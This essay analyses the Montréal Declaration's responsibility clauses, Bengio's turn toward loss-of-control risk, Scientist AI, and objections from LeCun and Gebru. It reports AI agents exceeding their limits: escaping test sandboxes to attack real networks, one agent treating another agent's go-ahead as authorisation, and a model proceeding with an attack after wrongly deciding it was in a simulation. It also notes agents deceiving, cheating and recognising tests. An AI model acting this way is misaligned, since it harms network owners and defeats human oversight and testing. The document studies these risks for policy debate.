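The responsibility principle requires people to make certain decisions. Under clause 9.2, a human being must make the final decision when it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, if "time and circumstance permit". Clause 9.3 reserves every decision to kill for human beings and has no such exception.

These clauses suit a system that makes a recommendation and then waits, such as a program that advises a judge on bail. An agent that breaks into a network makes thousands of small choices, too fast for anyone to approve each one, and none of them looks like a final decision about a person. In one episode at OpenAI, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems. Another agent posted a message to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorisation, so the permission step involved no human.

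Clause 9.3 is firmer but narrow: it forbids people to hand over a decision to kill. It works as a limit on weapons but hardly covers accidents. A system that caused deaths while pursuing some other goal might never make a decision that anyone would recognise as one to kill, and no one would have delegated it.

Clause 9.1 makes only human beings responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. Clause 9.4 adds that people who negligently allow a system to commit an offence are responsible for it. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by blaming a rogue model. California argues similarly in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replies in part that it had tested the environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. Negligence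 depends on whether the company should have expected unknown flaws, and a company that rewards models for finding such flaws in a test has good reason to expect them. A court has yet to decide on these allegations.

Under Clause 9.5, by contrast, it is unreasonable to blame developers or users for harm if the system is "proven to be reliable" and they used it as intended. OpenAI could not rely on this clause, because under the glossary a system is reliable only when it does its task "in expected fashion", and OpenAI's agents did not. Anthropic could not easily rely on it either, because Anthropic had never intended to run its tests on machines with internet access.

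The clause would cause more trouble when failures are rarer and worse. Suppose an agent completes 999,999 of a million tasks as expected and causes a disaster in the last one. It is 99.9999 per cent reliable, and the glossary requires only 51 per cent. The definition counts successes but ignores how much harm a failure does, so the gap that clause 8.2 leaves around rare disasters also affects who can be blamed for them.

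Reliability is also harder to prove when a system reacts to signs of testing. One of Anthropic's models noted in its reasoning that its planned attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. If a model can behave differently when it believes its surroundings aren't real, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior outside it. A sensible reader would therefore require much more than a high success rate before accepting the excuse in clause 9.5. The general duty of prudence supports that reading, because a developer who knew that failure could be catastrophic had reason to guard against it even if it was rare.

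### What other charters of the period covered

AI charters in 2018 did not normally mention extinction. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines, including the Montréal Declaration, and reported that none discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's).

This is not true of all 21, because they include the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published these in 2017. One principle calls for planning for and mitigating catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Hagendorff generally ignored isolated mentions but made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist of nothing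 else. The Asilomar text has 646 words by his count, so he should have applied the exception to it.

His observation holds for the Montréal Declaration. The preamble lists dangers such as lost choices, disrupted work, political influence, inequality and damage to the environment, but none approaches the kind of catastrophe that the Asilomar text describes. The Declaration is more than seven times as long as the Asilomar text, so the drafters had room for the subject. The difference in approach also has a practical effect, since a rule based on expected impact would rank the invented system with a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths first, while clause 8.2 ranks it second.

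The organisers' reason for omitting the subject, given in June 2018, was that morally reflective machines were too far off to anticipate. This is more convincing than Hagendorff's explanation. Hagendorff suggested that guidelines omitted the subject because computer scientists had written most of them, and that "real" experts found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. That fits the Declaration badly, because at least four philosophers helped write it and one of them led the work.

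Hagendorff's comparison also understates the Declaration's coverage of a related subject, human oversight. His table marks the Declaration as covering dual use but not "human oversight, control, auditing", although clauses 5.7, 9.2 and 9.3 address that subject. In the text, he says it is the only guideline to address democratic control of AI. The Declaration gives much more attention to who should control AI than to the possibility of a system that people could not control.

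### The objection that the Declaration looks too far ahead

The Declaration has also drawn the opposite legal criticism, that its drafters treated harm as a future possibility when algorithms were already harming people. Police were using facial recognition, and governments were using automated tools to decide who could cross a border or receive benefits. On this view, a charter about future "development" lets its signatories promise good conduct without answering for what they have already built or asking whether some systems should exist. The public workshops arguably encouraged this focus on future harm by using stories set in 2025.

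The objection is strong against the workshops and the preamble but weaker against the clauses on flaws, because clauses 5.4 and 8.5 apply to errors that someone has already found and clause 5.7 applies to systems while they run. The objection is also compatible with the complaint that the Declaration neglects catastrophe. The drafters focused mostly on everyday services in the near future, which left out both people whom older systems had already harmed and disasters that more powerful systems might cause.

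But the two complaints lead to different priorities. If legislators have time for only one law, a rule on automated benefit decisions would help people who are suffering now, while a rule on testing powerful agents might prevent a much larger harm whose probability nobody knows. The Declaration does not rank these aims. The incidents of 2026 bring them slightly closer together, because the record of past harm now includes agents that escaped their tests. A developer who studied that record would find evidence of this danger that the drafters did not have.

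## How Yoshua Bengio came to warn of losing control

Within a week of the Declaration's launch, Bengio's *The Montréal Declaration* (2018) explained to general readers why he supported it. He began with dual use, which he thought had become a practical concern for AI because companies such as Facebook and Google were investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the field.

Lethal autonomous weapons had concerned Bengio from the start. He wrote that machines do not understand the moral context of killing and that such weapons could destabilise the world order. He also feared that automation would put millions of people out of work, and he favoured a form of guaranteed income. As an example of discrimination, he described a feedback loop in policing. A program marks a neighbourhood as risky, so the police send more officers, who record more crimes, and the new records make the neighbourhood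 look riskier.

In all these cases the system does roughly what its owner wants. Bengio did not mention systems that act against their makers' intentions. He already wanted binding rules, since he wrote that governments would have to force businesses to use methods that reduce discrimination. When he later demanded regulation, he was still asking for binding rules, but to prevent a different danger.

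### The change of mind in 2023

In August 2023, Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* described how his views had shifted. He had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Bengio understood the argument intellectually, but it did not shake his belief that AI research was on a good course. He expected a ban on autonomous weapons and rules against discrimination to be enough.

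Bengio listed the reasons that had reassured him. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries" away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought nobody could design safeguards for machines without knowing how they would work. Nearly all of these reasons depended on human-level AI being distant, so a shorter forecast would undermine most of them at once.

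ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, led Bengio to shorten his forecast for human-level AI. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power, longer training or better data rather than any new design principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning such models lacked. In 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

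The new forecast was Bengio's personal judgement. His surprise at ChatGPT is evidence that his old forecast was wrong, but weaker evidence that the new one is right. He has kept fairly close to the new forecast. In a Security Council briefing in September 2025, summarised in the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, he said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years.

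Bengio also did not expect AI to stop at the human level. Following Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, he argued that computers can pass on what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second.

Bengio's view of misuse changed too. A small amount of inexpensive extra training can turn a harmless model into a tool for an attacker. He later gave the US Senate the example of Llama 2, an open-weight model made by Meta, whose safety protections could be removed for a few hundred dollars.

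Bengio recalled that before 2023 he had never asked himself "whether some code should not be put in everyones' hands". Yet the Declaration, which lists him as an author, had raised almost exactly that question in clause 8.2 in 2018. He was one of many authors, and the clause seems to have been added late, so he may have given it little thought. He may also have remembered himself as more naive than he was. Either way, the clause is poor evidence that Bengio himself foresaw in 2018 what he warned of five years later.

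### Caution for scientists and caution for decision-makers

In his 2023 account, Bengio argues for acting before the evidence is in. His argument rests on a distinction between caution in science and caution in decisions, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Scientific caution means avoiding claims that the data cannot support, while caution in decisions means preparing for a disaster that may never come.

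His example is a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent, thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every necessary precaution.

Fermi's estimate would be too low to meet the high-probability test in clause 8.2. Szilard's attitude is closer to the precautionary principle and to the Declaration's general duty to anticipate harm. Bengio has since set his own threshold far below Fermi's estimate, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

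The example relies on hindsight, since Fermi's own team produced a chain reaction in 1942. Szilard's rule would seem wasteful if judged by a list of feared inventions that came to nothing. His career also shows how hard it is to tell which action is cautious. He urged physicists to keep their fission results secret, much as clause 8.2 would advise, but he also helped persuade the American government to study the bomb because he feared that Germany would build it first. AI companies now give a similar reason for not slowing down.

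Taken literally, the 1 per cent threshold is open to the same objection as a strict precautionary principle. Delay also does harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The argument is stronger for harm that nobody can undo, such as a permanent loss of control, because there would be no chance to correct the mistake. A late cure, by contrast, still helps those alive to receive it.

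By 2026 Bengio relied less on arguments about what was unknown. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI's risks. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him saying that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs that AI systems deceive, cheat and recognize when they are being tested.

### Scientist AI

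Bengio's technical proposal follows from his diagnosis of why AI agents misbehave, which he set out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September 2026. Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous quantity of text written by people pursuing their own goals. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters like.

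The resulting system acts as if it were still seeking those rewards. Some of its goals are vague, because what pleases a rater is not always true or safe. Others are means to an end, because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation and gains control of its surroundings. A more capable model is better at finding ways to reach its goals, so Bengio expects this kind of misbehaviour to get worse unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

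At a meeting during the UN General Assembly later that month, he said an AI system would be seriously dangerous only if it had a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act (ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)). Isolation and monitoring address the surroundings, while Scientist AI is meant to remove the goal.

Bengio and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), explicitly citing the precautionary principle. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the system should report how likely each answer is rather than choose one. It is supposed to explain the world without trying to change it or please anyone.

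Such a system could help human researchers and also act as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, presented this as a possible path towards safe agents and said regulation was also needed. He founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to build such systems. LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

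The main objections are older than the proposal, because researchers have argued for years about whether AI should be a tool or an agent. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools. A company that lets its AI act saves the time and wages of a person carrying out its advice, and a system that can choose its own experiments learns faster. Companies have since rushed into agents, which supports his argument. The guardrail is Bengio's best reply because it lets companies keep their agents, but they would still have to accept its cost and its refusals.

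A user could also build an agent around Scientist AI by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. The combined system would seek the goal even though Scientist AI itself has none. Scientist AI might therefore reduce the danger of losing control while leaving the danger of misuse much the same. Its operators would still have to decide who may use it and which questions it may answer.

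Even if each action carries little risk, the guardrail may allow a large total risk over many actions. Suppose it allows any action with at most a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an agent takes 10,000 actions at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A useful guardrail would have to judge whole plans or use far smaller limits, and an estimate of one in a billion is hard to check for a kind of event that has never happened.

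Given these objections, Scientist AI is a reasonable research programme but not yet a safeguard that a regulator could rely on. Bengio told Wiblin that the stakes justified trying several approaches.

### The speech to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He spoke of his children and grandson, but most of the speech, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, concerned what governments should require. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists; the concentration of power; and loss of control. His main evidence for loss of control was that summer's incidents involving AI agents.

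He asked the Council to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, to deploy. They would monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition. The most advanced AI would need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, and its makers would have to carry liability insurance.

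| | Prudence principle (2018) | Bengio's demands (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Harmful use, danger to public health or safety, abuse of personal data | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control |
| When the duty begins | A general duty during development; tests before the system reaches the market | Before training, and again before deployment |
| Who must prove what | Developers must pass tests, open to authorities, of reliability, security and integrity | Developers must show independent experts that the system is safe |
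| Who enforces it | Nobody; the Declaration is voluntary | Licensing bodies and insurers, with international agreements behind them |

The most important difference is that Bengio's rule applies before a model is trained. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a test before market launch would not have applied to it. Under Bengio's rule, OpenAI would still have had to make its case.

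It is less clear what a developer could prove before the system exists. Experts could examine the security of the computers, the planned rewards and a forecast of the model's abilities, but the forecast may be wrong. Bengio also wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If that is still true and regulators demand real proof, they could not license any powerful agent, and the scheme would amount to a moratorium. If they accept less, as medical regulators do when they approve a drug with known side effects, the outcome depends on how much risk they tolerate, and the speech did not specify a limit.

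Insurance would work best for harms of moderate size. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to improve before anyone sues. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that kills millions, so several countries cap what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Protection against the largest dangers would have to come mostly from licensing.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. A week before the speech, Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls in an interview published by RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight on the eve of the Council meeting. At the UN that week, however, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared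 governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States can veto any Council resolution, so binding rules would need another route, such as national licensing laws or a treaty among willing countries.

### LeCun's objection: bad engineering

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, but he rejects their warnings. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the agent incidents and called them "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and they escaped because the companies had designed their sandboxes (isolated test environments) horribly.

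Eleven days later, LeCun made a broader case in Seoul. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many fields, and that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft.

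LeCun is largely right about the sandboxes, since better isolation would probably have prevented the incidents. But the agents did more than people had asked of them, because the companies had assigned them invented targets rather than real ones. His exception for software is also large, because an agent needs software skill to break into a network.

Bengio accepts that cybersecurity and monitoring are necessary but denies that they can be the only safeguards. He said at the UN that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI will get through the defences. It might do so by persuading a person to help, without defeating any technical barrier. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle whether he is right, because they involved weak defences. A better test would be whether capable agents still escape from environments that competent security teams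 have built and monitored.

Bengio's argument about fine-tuning is stronger than LeCun's for open-weight models. The Llama 2 example shows that other people can cheaply undo what a developer has done, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company released that model. LeCun's point about gradual progress is stronger, because gradual progress gives developers time to learn from small failures. But this helps only if they correct the causes before the next, more capable system arrives.

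The comparison with jet aircraft shows that Bengio and LeCun agree more than their language suggests. Aviation is safe partly because regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and Bengio cited aviation as a model for licensing. The two disagree mainly about whether engineers already know enough to write such certification standards for AI. LeCun thinks they do or soon will, while Bengio thinks the standards need a science of alignment that does not yet exist.

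LeCun also attributes much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and says that people in AI safety usually have an agenda. This may explain why some people worry, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Others suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. Bengio told the Council that he understood this distrust but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. LeCun himself called the companies' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which makes the advertising theory less plausible.

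### Gebru's objection: people and companies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, raises a different objection. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru published a reply with three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models. They argued that the letter distracted from harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power among a few people. They wrote that people and companies cause these harms, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible.

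Gebru went further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, *The TESCREAL bundle*. They argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose. They wanted developers to build well-defined systems for specific tasks instead. The objection also applies to Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own but is supposed to answer questions about almost anything.

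In his post on lying and cheating agents, Bengio explains that he uses words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand for what training produces, without claiming that the agents are conscious. He adds that this wording does not excuse the developers. He also blames the companies' choices in his speech, saying that their race "is not a law of nature".

Bengio also denies that concern about catastrophe requires neglecting present harm. He begins *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by recalling his earlier work on discrimination and on the concentration of expertise, power and capital. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a September 2023 article, he sorted AI's harms into deliberate misuse, unintended harm such as discrimination, and loss of control. By the 2026 speech, he had dropped discrimination from his list of main threats and added concentration of power. Gebru shares his concern about power, but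 the omission of discrimination partly supports her complaint.

Licensing would not close that gap. A program that wrongly stops someone's disability benefit can ruin a life, but it may be far too simple to need a licence for advanced AI. Incident reporting could serve both purposes if governments defined an incident broadly enough to include such a decision. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition but did not specify what it should include.
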